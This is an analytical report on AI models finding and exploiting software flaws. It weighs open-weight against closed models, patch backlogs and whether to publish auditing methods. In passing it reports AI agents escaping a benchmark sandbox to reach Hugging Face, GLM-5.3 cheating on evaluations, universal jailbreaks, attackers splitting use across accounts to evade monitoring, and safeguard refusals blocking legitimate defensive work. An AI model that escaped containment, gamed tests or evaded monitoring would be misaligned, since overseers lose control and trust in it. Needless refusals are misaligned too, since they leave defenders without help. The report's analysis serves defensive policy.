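Approval to use a service doesn't guarantee help with a particular task. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on US frontier models stopped them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

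A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which keeps its source code and details of unpatched flaws there. If it rents the same model through an outside service, the model may still be cheap and easy to replace, but the host receives the code.

Nobody can withdraw or change a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so a team that has measured a playbook's false positive rate on one can keep using exactly that model. With a closed model, the team would have to repeat its tests if the provider changed or retired it. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, along with private hosting and the freedom to adapt a model. It also warns that safeguards on released models can be removed and that copies can't be recalled.

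An open-weight model's licence can still impose limits. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes that model's terms as close to the permissive MIT licence, except for one clause with a $10 billion threshold.

### Hardware, skill and somewhere to test

The strongest open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would nearly fill eight of the 96 GB graphics cards that García-Carrasco and colleagues used for their local tests, leaving little room for the working memory the model also needs. For the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, OneNexus' *GLM 5.3 Flash MXFP4* lists about 306 GiB of weights in the published 8-bit version and 212 GiB after further compression, which would still require three of those cards.

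CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented data-centre chips. Renting avoids buying the hardware, but a rented server costs money even when idle. At $25 an hour, a server would cost $600 a day, so it would have to replace about 13 runs a day at AISI's price of $46 each to pay for itself. A company that scans code only occasionally would save money by paying per token, though it might still run its own copy for privacy.

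Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. The finding concerns general ability, and the lag could well be longer for difficult security work.

Speed is another hardware problem, and benchmark scores may not reflect it. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on exploit building with two- and six-hour limits, calculated as if the model produced 115 tokens per second. A local copy running at 23 tokens per second, about the speed of one of the Qwen models in García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests, would need roughly ten hours to do the work allowed under the two-hour limit.

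Running a model properly also takes skill. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 to check that a configuration error in its own installation wasn't making the model look worse. It also found that the model scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. A less experienced user might blame the model, or the prompts and methods they borrowed, for a fault in the installation. Even if the model is cheap, someone still has to choose what to audit and judge the results.

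To confirm a flaw, a team also needs a test environment with a working copy of the target program, which may be difficult to build and may depend on other services or special hardware. The environment must be isolated because agents sometimes leave their assigned workspace. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after escaping from an environment for ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark.

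Open-weight models need the same precautions. The testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete multistage attacks but, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). To prevent cheating in its own tests, Z.ai let the agent reach only approved internet addresses and, for CyberGym, also removed the code's version history. A team that skips such precautions may mistake a copied answer for a discovery.

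### Training instead of written instructions

A model can learn some of a playbook's habits in training instead of following the playbook. The developer gives the model many practice tasks and adjusts its parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. This suits security work because an execution check can often determine automatically whether an attempt succeeded. The security company Cantina trained its model apex-flash-1 this way.

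Much more detail is available for GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August after a short delay for safety testing. The *GLM-5.3* model card (Z.ai, 2026) attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Both versions started from the same base model.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, share of known flaws reproduced | 77.2% | 84.5% |
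| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours, of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours, of 869 | 39 | 130 |

The improvement in building exploits is much larger than the improvement in reproducing flaws. GLM-5.3 still solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the best model in Z.ai's comparison, which solved 216 in two hours and 293 in six. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%), but its lead over Fable is about ten of 1,507 tasks and could easily be due to chance. The model card describes CyberGym as a test of vulnerability discovery, although the benchmark's standard tasks require proof of a known flaw.

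It is unclear how much of the improvement came from security training. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The model card calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. Both accounts can be true, since post-training also improved ordinary programming. GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, up from 46.2. A model that handles long programming tasks better will probably also write better exploits.

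Training a model to use a method saves the context-window space that a long playbook would take up, and the model doesn't have to follow thousands of lines of instructions. But a team can't read what the model learned, correct it in a text editor or move it to a different model. A written playbook is also easier to fit to one company's products and rules.

Training may also make parts of a playbook unnecessary, which could be why GLM-5.1 gained so little from its own playbook in EvoHunt. A playbook that helps today's cheap models may do little for later ones if they learn the practices it describes during training.

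Open weights let anyone attempt this kind of training, but few people seem to do it with the largest models. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions of the model, but only three that someone had trained further.

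## What do attackers gain?

Attackers gain most in the days between a fix becoming public and users installing it. During 2026, AI models cut the work of turning a published fix into an exploit from weeks to hours. Anthropic showed this in June with a model that few people could use, and less than five months later Epoch AI reported similar results with one that anyone can download. In real attacks so far, however, most of the attackers known to have used public AI tools got in through weak passwords or old flaws.

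### Where attack and defence diverge

An attacker and a maintainer could use the same model, harness and playbook to find the picture viewer's missing length check and prove it with a crash. The maintainer would then fix the flaw and ask users to update, while the attacker would keep it secret and work on an exploit.

Attackers and defenders both write exploits, and defenders do it to learn how serious a flaw is. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) reused a harness and a grading program from Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla to measure how well models could attack people who hadn't yet updated Firefox.

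After finding a crash, an attacker has less sorting to do than a maintainer, who has to triage every report. The attacker needs only one working exploit and can discard the rest. But that exploit has to use a serious flaw and work on machines the attacker can't examine beforehand. An attacker probably wouldn't have wanted any of the 45 findings that curl received from Anthropic's scanner, since none was rated above low severity.

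### From a published fix to an exploit

Anyone can compare a program before and after a fix to see what changed, but working back from the change to an exploit used to take a specialist weeks. Xiao and colleagues tested how much of this work AI models could do, using 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. For each fix, they gave the models the changed lines of source code and copies of the engine from before and after the change.

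A second set was 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. For each of these, the models had only the compiled program, a machine-made reconstruction of its source code, and Microsoft's short public notice about the flaw. The models had three attempts at each flaw in both sets.

Most of the grading consisted of running the code and checking the result. A Firefox proof of concept had to crash the unpatched engine but not the patched one. A Firefox exploit had to read a secret that code from a web page should not be able to reach, and a Windows exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.8, which ran with its safeguards turned off and was the best of Anthropic's public models in the test.

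| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox proofs of concept, from 18 fixes | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows proofs of concept, from 21 fixes | 15 | 18 |
| Windows exploits | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 13 of those and a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. A company that uses these ratings to decide which updates can wait may therefore be delaying fixes for flaws that attackers can exploit.

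Xiao and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that a lone operator without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The Firefox exploits took 12 hours, even though the timings count only the fastest successful attempt at each flaw, and the Windows set cost well over a few thousand dollars. More than half of the fixes in each set produced no exploit. Specialists also built the test environment, which a lone operator would not have.

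The exploits also covered only part of an attack. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, so an attack on the full browser would have to get past more protections. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

In June, restricting access to Mythos Preview still seemed to offer some protection, because Anthropic's public models had managed so few exploits. By 29 October, it seemed to offer much less. Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. These exploits needed only one click from the victim, so they were closer to a real attack than Anthropic's test on the browser engine alone. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show which model is better at writing exploits.

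Mozilla had published those fixes in Firefox's source code but had not yet shipped them to users, so even someone who installed every update immediately would have had no protection. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to act before open-weight models gain the same abilities without the same safeguards. For this kind of attack, defenders had less than five months, measured from one report to the other.

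### Less time to update

The effect on an individual user is easy to calculate. If d is the number of days between a fix becoming public and the release that contains it, u is the number of days the user then takes to install the release, and e is the number of days an attacker needs to build an exploit, then

days exposed = d + u − e

and a result below zero means that the user has updated in time.

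For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median d was 19 days. Suppose a user installs each release two days after it comes out, and so has the fix by day 21. An attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit is too late, but one who needs half a day can use it against this user for 20.5 days. Slow attackers used to be common. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

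Building exploits even faster would now change little, because cutting e from 12 hours to one hour adds less than half a day of exposure. The delays that matter are the defenders'. Mozilla has moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor Firefox releases. If a fix waited no more than seven days for a release, the same user would be exposed for at most 8.5 days.

With Windows, most fixes and updates come out on the same day, so nearly all the delay is in installation. Xiao and colleagues' example of fairly quick installation is Microsoft's automated patching service, which typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Medical devices and industrial control systems are more exposed because they often have to wait for a fixed maintenance window.

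An attacker may not always need the published fix to find a flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes an open-source developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, and whose agents found it before the patch was public. This is one person's experience, and an outsider might need a better hint. But open-source projects often discuss serious flaws privately while they prepare a fix, which is riskier if a rumour is enough to find the flaw.

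Cheaper exploits could also change whom attackers target. An exploit that takes an expert several weeks to develop is too valuable to risk on a small company, since using it may lead to its discovery. If an exploit costs $1,000 or $2,000, an attacker can afford to lose it.

### Monitoring, restriction and recall

Requests to a closed model pass through servers that its developer or a hosting partner controls. The developer can look for signs of an attack, refuse requests, close accounts and improve the safeguards for every user at once. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in China who had tried several AI systems. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules. It said that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had also disabled an account it believed belonged to the hacker.

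When an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer, its developer receives no record of what people ask it and may not know who has the files. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one or stop users from removing its safeguards.

The developer's control is therefore strongest before release. According to Axios, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, during the two-week delay before it released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that anyone could download the model after that, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

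A model's built-in safeguards offer some protection against users who don't alter the model, but the safety nonprofit SaferAI found none when it tested the earlier GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it. Such refusals can also hinder defenders, as they did in Hugging Face's investigation.

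CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks. SaferAI's result therefore doesn't mean that the model will help with every request. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only what people can obtain by prompting.

Attackers can get around the safeguards on closed models too. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attackers also hide heavy use of closed models by spreading it over many accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The main difference from open-weight models is that a closed model's developer can still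 respond if it discovers such abuse.

The difference is smaller when attackers rent an open-weight model instead of running it themselves. The hacker Unit 42 described used DeepSeek through its developer's own service, where the developer could in principle have seen the requests and closed the account. Many criminals may also rent, because the best open-weight models need expensive hardware. Running a local copy hides the requests from any provider, but the victim's network can still record the attack. A security executive quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* overstates this in warning that attackers with a local copy could operate with "zero visibility to any provider or defender".

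### Public tools in real attacks

Laboratory studies are better evidence of what models can do than criminals' forums, which mainly show what people hope to do with them. About a week after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use it. The consultant who described these discussions also told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malware seen in real attacks weren't very good.

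Google's May report describes the confirmed use most similar to the methods in the earlier sections. A group that Google suspects of links to China deployed two public tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Strix uses several agents to find and validate vulnerabilities, much like the harnesses that companies use on their own code. Google reports no successful break-in with either tool.

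Google also saw attackers experiment with a public Claude Code skill that they only had to download. The skill draws on more than 85,000 vulnerability cases that the Chinese bug bounty platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016.

The same report has the best evidence that criminals have used AI to find a new flaw. A criminal group had a zero-day exploit that bypassed the second login step in a popular administration program, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Google has high confidence that a model helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code had the tidy, heavily explained style typical of AI and included an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google believes its discovery of the plan may have stopped them. Nothing in the report connects this flaw to a public harness.

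In other cases, a public tool was present but its contribution is unclear. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports that a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) states that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI in these attacks, a public platform that Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* says combines more than 100 security tools with ready-made roles and skills.

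The evidence for this is narrower. SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that 21 internet addresses had run CyberStrikeAI and that one of them had communicated with the hacked firewalls. The attacker probably used the platform, but AWS attributes the scale of the campaign to commercial AI services and the scripts those services generated. CyberInsider reports that Cisco Talos researchers also found the public tools PentestGPT and DeepAudit on servers belonging to a criminal group, UAT-10147. Talos's Baccio writes that the group uses AI to automate exploits and write malicious software, but finding the tools on its servers doesn't show which of these tasks they were used for.

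The table also includes Unit 42's case and a July attack on Taiwan's government. In both, the attackers built their systems on general-purpose agent software, not security tools.

| Target | Public AI software | How the attackers got in |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls in over 55 countries | CyberStrikeAI, probably | Weak passwords |
| Web servers attacked by UAT-10147 | PentestGPT and DeepAudit | Mostly known vulnerabilities |
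| Organisations in Unit 42's case | Hermes Agent | Known vulnerabilities, exploited by hand |
| Taiwan's government | Hermes Agent and OpenClaw | Weak passwords and server flaws |

None of these break-ins is known to have depended on a new vulnerability that AI found by reading source code. In the case Unit 42 reported, DeepSeek chose targets and looked up known flaws without help. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems that ran a certain automation program and found three with vulnerable versions, but failed to break into any. The hacker who used it stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, working by hand.

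The agents in the Taiwan attack reviewed sample code for the government's login system, but this led to no confirmed exploit. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the breaches came from flaws that ordinary external testing could have found. The agents contributed speed, mapping 21 connected systems, taking over 85 accounts and copying more than 2,500 personnel records in four days.

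SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* has an exaggerated title. People chose the target, set the goals and assembled the system, and Tenable prefers the term "near-autonomous". Taiwan's digital ministry has confirmed the attack, but only one company, Dream, has published an analysis of the attackers' files. The suggestion that the attackers were Chinese depends on that analysis.

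### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Tenable, which sells tools for reducing exposure to attacks, calls the methods in these cases "additive, not transformative". The techniques were familiar, and AI let the attackers apply them faster and to more targets at once. Governments and wealthy criminal groups could already pay specialists to study patches, so a model mostly saves them money and time. Even in Mandiant's 2020 analysis, nine of the 25 n-days took less than a month to exploit.

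An intrusion also needs more than a vulnerability. Xiao and colleagues list finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection among the other steps. Suppose a campaign takes 50 days, 30 of them spent on the exploit. If a model cuts those 30 days to half a day, the campaign still takes 20.5 days. The Taiwan attack suggests that agents can shorten some of the other steps too, but they still have trouble with targets that have good basic defences. AWS found that the firewall attacker failed repeatedly against patched systems and usually moved on to easier ones.

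Downloading a tool doesn't give an attacker a working operation. Dream, as quoted by CyberScoop, said that a system like the one used in Taiwan takes careful adjustment to the task and "more work than ‘just’ running a model". Tenable argues that the barrier to such attacks has collapsed, since a lone hacker built a comparable system. But that hacker's automated attacks all failed, which weakens the comparison.

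The known cases may underestimate what attackers can do now. The firewall campaign, the recorded DeepSeek session and the Taiwan attack all took place before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, so they show little about open-weight models that can build exploits well. Investigators learned about all three because the attackers left their files exposed online. More careful attackers, who are probably also more skilled, would not appear in this record.

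Attackers of middling skill may gain the most. The firewall attacker AWS described could run standard tools against hundreds of organisations but couldn't compile a custom exploit or repair one that failed. A reliable way to turn fixes into exploits would supply the skill this attacker lacked. Government agencies already employ people with that skill, and beginners would still struggle with the rest of the intrusion.

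## What do defenders gain, and should the methods be shared openly?

Defenders have used AI auditing methods to fix hundreds of flaws in widely used software, but they now find flaws faster than they can fix them. This backlog affects the dispute over publishing the methods, because an attacker can use a published method the same day, but the method makes users safer only after someone fixes the flaws it finds and users install the fixes.

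### Firefox and 19 open-source projects

In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, it had fixed 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March. The table shows how the April bugs were found. Three of its figures are approximate because Mozilla split 111 of the bugs only roughly into thirds.

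| Source of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mozilla's AI pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| The same pipeline and model, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore found nearly three-quarters of them. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 as high severity, which means that ordinary browsing could trigger them. It doesn't usually build exploits to confirm this. One such bug is rarely enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox. April's total may not be typical of later months, because a first scan with a stronger model finds flaws that have built up over years. One of these was about 20 years old.

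Mozilla started with the public model Opus 4.6 and a harness built on its existing fuzzing system. Each copy of the harness looked for bugs in one file and ran test cases to check suspected bugs. Once the system worked, Mozilla found it trivial to switch models, and a better model improved the search, the test cases and the explanations.

However, much of that system is specific to Firefox. It selects where to search, identifies bugs that Mozilla already knows about and tracks the rest until a fix ships. Mozilla developed it with constant feedback from the engineers who received the reports. Another project could reuse the harness but would have to build its own version of the surrounding system, and would need people to write the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort.

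Few open-source projects have that many people. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme that began in June, engineers from Trail of Bits work full-time with the model GPT-5.5-Cyber to help such projects. By 22 June they had worked on 19 projects, identified hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches. Many other issues were still in private disclosure. OpenAI didn't publish exact counts, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the findings led to a fix. An engineer reviewed every finding before a maintainer saw it, because the models produced many false positives.

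The engineers built tools that the projects can keep using. One pipeline reads public records of old vulnerabilities, extracts the mistake behind each one and searches other code for the same mistake. After a fix to the picture viewer, for example, it might look for unchecked length fields in other image libraries. The engineers also used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a fuzzing lab in less than a day, which Trail of Bits estimates would have taken at least several weeks by hand.

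Small teams have published less. Provos reports that the IronCurtain workflow found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, at least one of them with the open-weight GLM 5.1. AISLE's scan with a very cheap model also led to a confirmed bug in FreeBSD. According to Axios, Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, and has offered to scan maintainers' public code.

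These results come from an expert and from companies that sell AI products. Accounts of ordinary small firms running a downloaded harness on their own code are harder to find, perhaps because firms have little reason to publicize flaws in their products.

### Advantages that attackers lack

A company can give its agents the source code of its own products, its internal documentation and a working copy of the system to test. An outsider often has none of these. McIntosh's agents, for instance, had to study Windows from a reconstruction of its code. Attackers can read the same open-source code as the maintainers, so the maintainers' main advantage is that they can change it.

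Defenders can also check a change before it reaches users. Mozilla plans to scan patches as developers add them to Firefox. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, three of which were fixed within days of entering the code. If developers fix a flaw before releasing the faulty version, ordinary users never run that version, and attackers gain nothing by studying the fix.

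Developers can sometimes close off a whole type of attack. JavaScript objects inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes, and researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes in the privileged part of the browser. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each case. It later saw in its harness's logs that the models had often tried this route and failed. A change like this also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

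A single fix can also make an exploit useless to everyone who has it. OpenAI found a Firefox flaw with GPT-5.5 during safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers demonstrate new exploits. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. OpenAI attributes the withdrawals to the patch. If that is right, several teams had probably found the same flaw independently.

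### More findings than fixes

Repairs fell far behind discovery in Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, the scan produced 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities. By 22 May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 as real and of high or critical severity, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of those to maintainers, and maintainers had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes quickly enough.

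If all 75 patches date from the roughly six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers were fixing about 50 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need another nine months for the rest of the 530 and about two and a half years for all 1,587. The pace may well have increased since, because some of the reports were probably very recent when Anthropic counted. But as long as maintainers' capacity limits how many flaws get fixed, another thousand findings would only add to the backlog.

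Users then have to install the fix. The software blog jyn.dev argues that this is the hardest part, because updating a critical system often requires physical access or a careful rollout in stages. A patched Linux kernel doesn't help a power company that runs Windows Server 2012. Some old devices will never get a fix because their makers no longer support them, so their owners have to replace them or isolate them from the network.

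In October, six months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that risk had not yet fallen enough. It has funded work to fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a fund of $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. Credits pay for a model's work, such as drafting and testing patches, but volunteers still need time to review the results.

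OpenAI's Linux pipeline includes automatic patching, which can relieve some of the pressure on maintainers. But the P2Patch experiment showed that patches can pass their checks and still leave a flaw open, so maintainers can't safely accept them without reading them.

If repair is the bottleneck, a project with a fixed budget should spend less on finding flaws and more on confirming them, fixing them and releasing the patches. jyn.dev recommends that companies hire engineers mainly to triage, patch and deploy, and to adapt fixes to older versions still in use. Whoever runs a large scan can help by sending maintainers the most serious reachable flaws first, each with a tested patch.

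Holding back the other reports has a cost, because someone else may find the same flaws. If an attacker has a chance q of finding a particular flaw in any month, the chance of this happening during m months of secrecy is

1 − (1 − q)^m

Over three months, that is about 6% if q is 2%, and 27% if q is 10%. These values of q are invented, but q probably rises as capable models become cheaper. jyn.dev therefore argues for shorter embargoes, the periods during which a flaw stays secret while maintainers prepare a fix. Shorter embargoes conflict with the maintainers' request for slower reporting, unless maintainers get enough help to work faster.

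### How much is a head start worth?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI treats the time open-weight models take to catch up, recently about half a year, as time for defenders in general to prepare.

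The lag is a poor deadline because nobody knows its length in advance. On 24 June, Converge Digest (2026) reported a forecast by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, that advanced hacking abilities could reach open-weight models within 7 to 10 months. Three months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. A company that had planned around even the 7-month estimate would have been less than halfway through its schedule.

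A head start protects users only if defenders can find, confirm and fix a flaw, release the fix and get it installed before attackers catch up. Suppose attackers are six months behind, a team finds a flaw in the first month, and the maintainers take two more months to fix it. A browser that updates itself could be safe by the fourth month. A hospital scanner that receives updates once a year might remain vulnerable for another year, during which attackers could use the published fix to locate the flaw. The browser's users benefit, but the hospital may end up worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

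A head start also covers only what the restricted model does better than public ones. Public models can already find many flaws, and attackers can use them too. Each new restricted model may give defenders another lead, but they will start with whatever is left of the previous backlog.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has questioned whether the head start was needed. In early autumn, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and admits that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting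 it.

The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about the risk in April, because by late August defenders had had nearly five months to use Mythos Preview. Lambert's comparison can't show whether the model was harmless or the head start worked. The October disclosures are ambiguous too, because successful defensive scanning would also produce a surge in published vulnerabilities.

### The case for publishing methods

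Provos compares AI harnesses with four security tools that caused the same worry. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made exploits for testing systems, nmap finds the machines and services on a network, Burp Suite tests web applications, and AFL is a fuzzer. Attackers can use all four, but the security community decided each time that defenders should have them too.

The comparison is weakest for nmap and Metasploit. Nmap doesn't look for new flaws in source code. Metasploit's exploits are mostly for known flaws, so a defender can usually respond by installing an update, whereas a harness can find a flaw that has no fix. AFL is a better precedent because it also finds unknown flaws. Defenders adopted these tools after they were published, but that doesn't show what would have happened if the tools had stayed private.

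Provos also argues that cheaper investigations let defenders audit more software. At $30 per investigation, a team with $3,000 could audit 100 libraries once, while at $150 it could audit 20. Many small libraries get no security review, so a rough audit of each might prevent more harm than repeated searches of a few famous programs. The audits prevent harm only if someone can fix the flaws they find.

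If the methods stayed private, defenders would also depend more on companies that may refuse to help. Provos needed a working exploit to confirm how serious the 18-year-old library flaw was, but a commercial model's safeguards stopped the work partway. A well-funded attacker with an unrestricted model would not have faced those safeguards.

Publishing a method lets outsiders check how well it works. Xue and colleagues could test five security skills on several models because the skills were public, and found that the benefit varied greatly from model to model. If methods stayed private, buyers would have to rely on the vendors' own figures.

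### The case for restraint

Attackers can copy a method as soon as it appears, and some already use public tools. They may also be able to use it sooner than defenders. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* identifies the main national security risk as defenders failing to keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automation. A hospital has to test an update before installing it, but an attacker whose exploit fails can try another target.

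EvoHunt reports that GLM-5.1's playbook, with an adapter, helped a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model more than it helped GLM-5.1 itself. Models of that size run on a single high-end graphics card, so a published playbook may give the most help to people with modest equipment, including criminals.

Withholding a method is useful only if it keeps attackers from getting a comparable one, which is doubtful. evilsocket rebuilt Cloudflare's harness from a public description. Some attackers don't need a special method. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers at OALABS studied the hacker's files and found that many of the requests were vague and showed little skill, and that Claude filled in the gaps.

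Because these methods are easy to rebuild, there is also less reason to publish them. A competent security team could write its own harness, so it gains less from downloading one. Volunteers gain more from a ready-made package, but they have the least time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

Authors can publish some parts of a harness and withhold others. Overloaded maintainers need triage tools that merge duplicate reports and correct inflated severity ratings. Publishing these tools carries little risk because attackers have little use for them. Detailed instructions for turning a crash into an exploit are much riskier to publish, even though defenders sometimes need them to judge severity. The risk of publishing most other parts of a harness is between the two, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws and prove that they are real.

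### Five ways to control access

Companies and researchers have made different choices about what to release and to whom.

| Approach | Example | Who can use it | Can the owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Provos's IronCurtain | Anyone | No |
| Publication after review | EvoHunt's advice | Anyone, without the parts removed | No |
| Vetted access to a model | Anthropic's verification programme | Approved security professionals | Yes |
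| Results without direct access | Claude Security | Business customers | Yes |
| Delayed release of weights | GLM-5.3 | Selected partners, then anyone | Only before release |

Wang and colleagues, who released EvoHunt's materials, advise reviewing such materials before publishing them. An agent's logs can contain a working exploit for an unfixed flaw. A review can remove the exploit, but the remaining playbook will still work for attackers.

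OpenAI similarly withholds details of exploits found through Patch the Planet while fixes are in progress, and plans to publish technical reports later. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly. It made an exception for a small sample of the April bugs to show other projects how good the models had become.

Anthropic has published methods while restricting its strongest models. It released its skills and sample pipeline in May, when only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so it apparently considered the model more dangerous than the methods. In June, Anthropic said it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model generally and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. By August it had made Claude Fable 5 broadly available, but blocked cyber work that could serve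 attack as well as defence, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users.

Vetting uses information that a model's safeguards don't have. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one of the Addis Ababa hacker's requests as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren says this is because legitimate security work and criminal hacking look the same unless you know the user's intent. That observation supports checking who the users are while the strongest models remain closed, although Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle". Vetting's main drawback is that it can exclude small teams that would use the model well.

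Anthropic gives those teams results without direct access to the model. Claude Security uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns findings with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. Anthropic's OSS Scanner scans open-source projects for free.

This limits what an attacker could do with a scan but doesn't make the output harmless. Xiao and colleagues describe a patch as a roadmap to the bug. Someone could have a widely used library scanned, keep the suggested fix private, and use a different model to build an exploit from it. The protection depends partly on who the customers are and whose code they submit.

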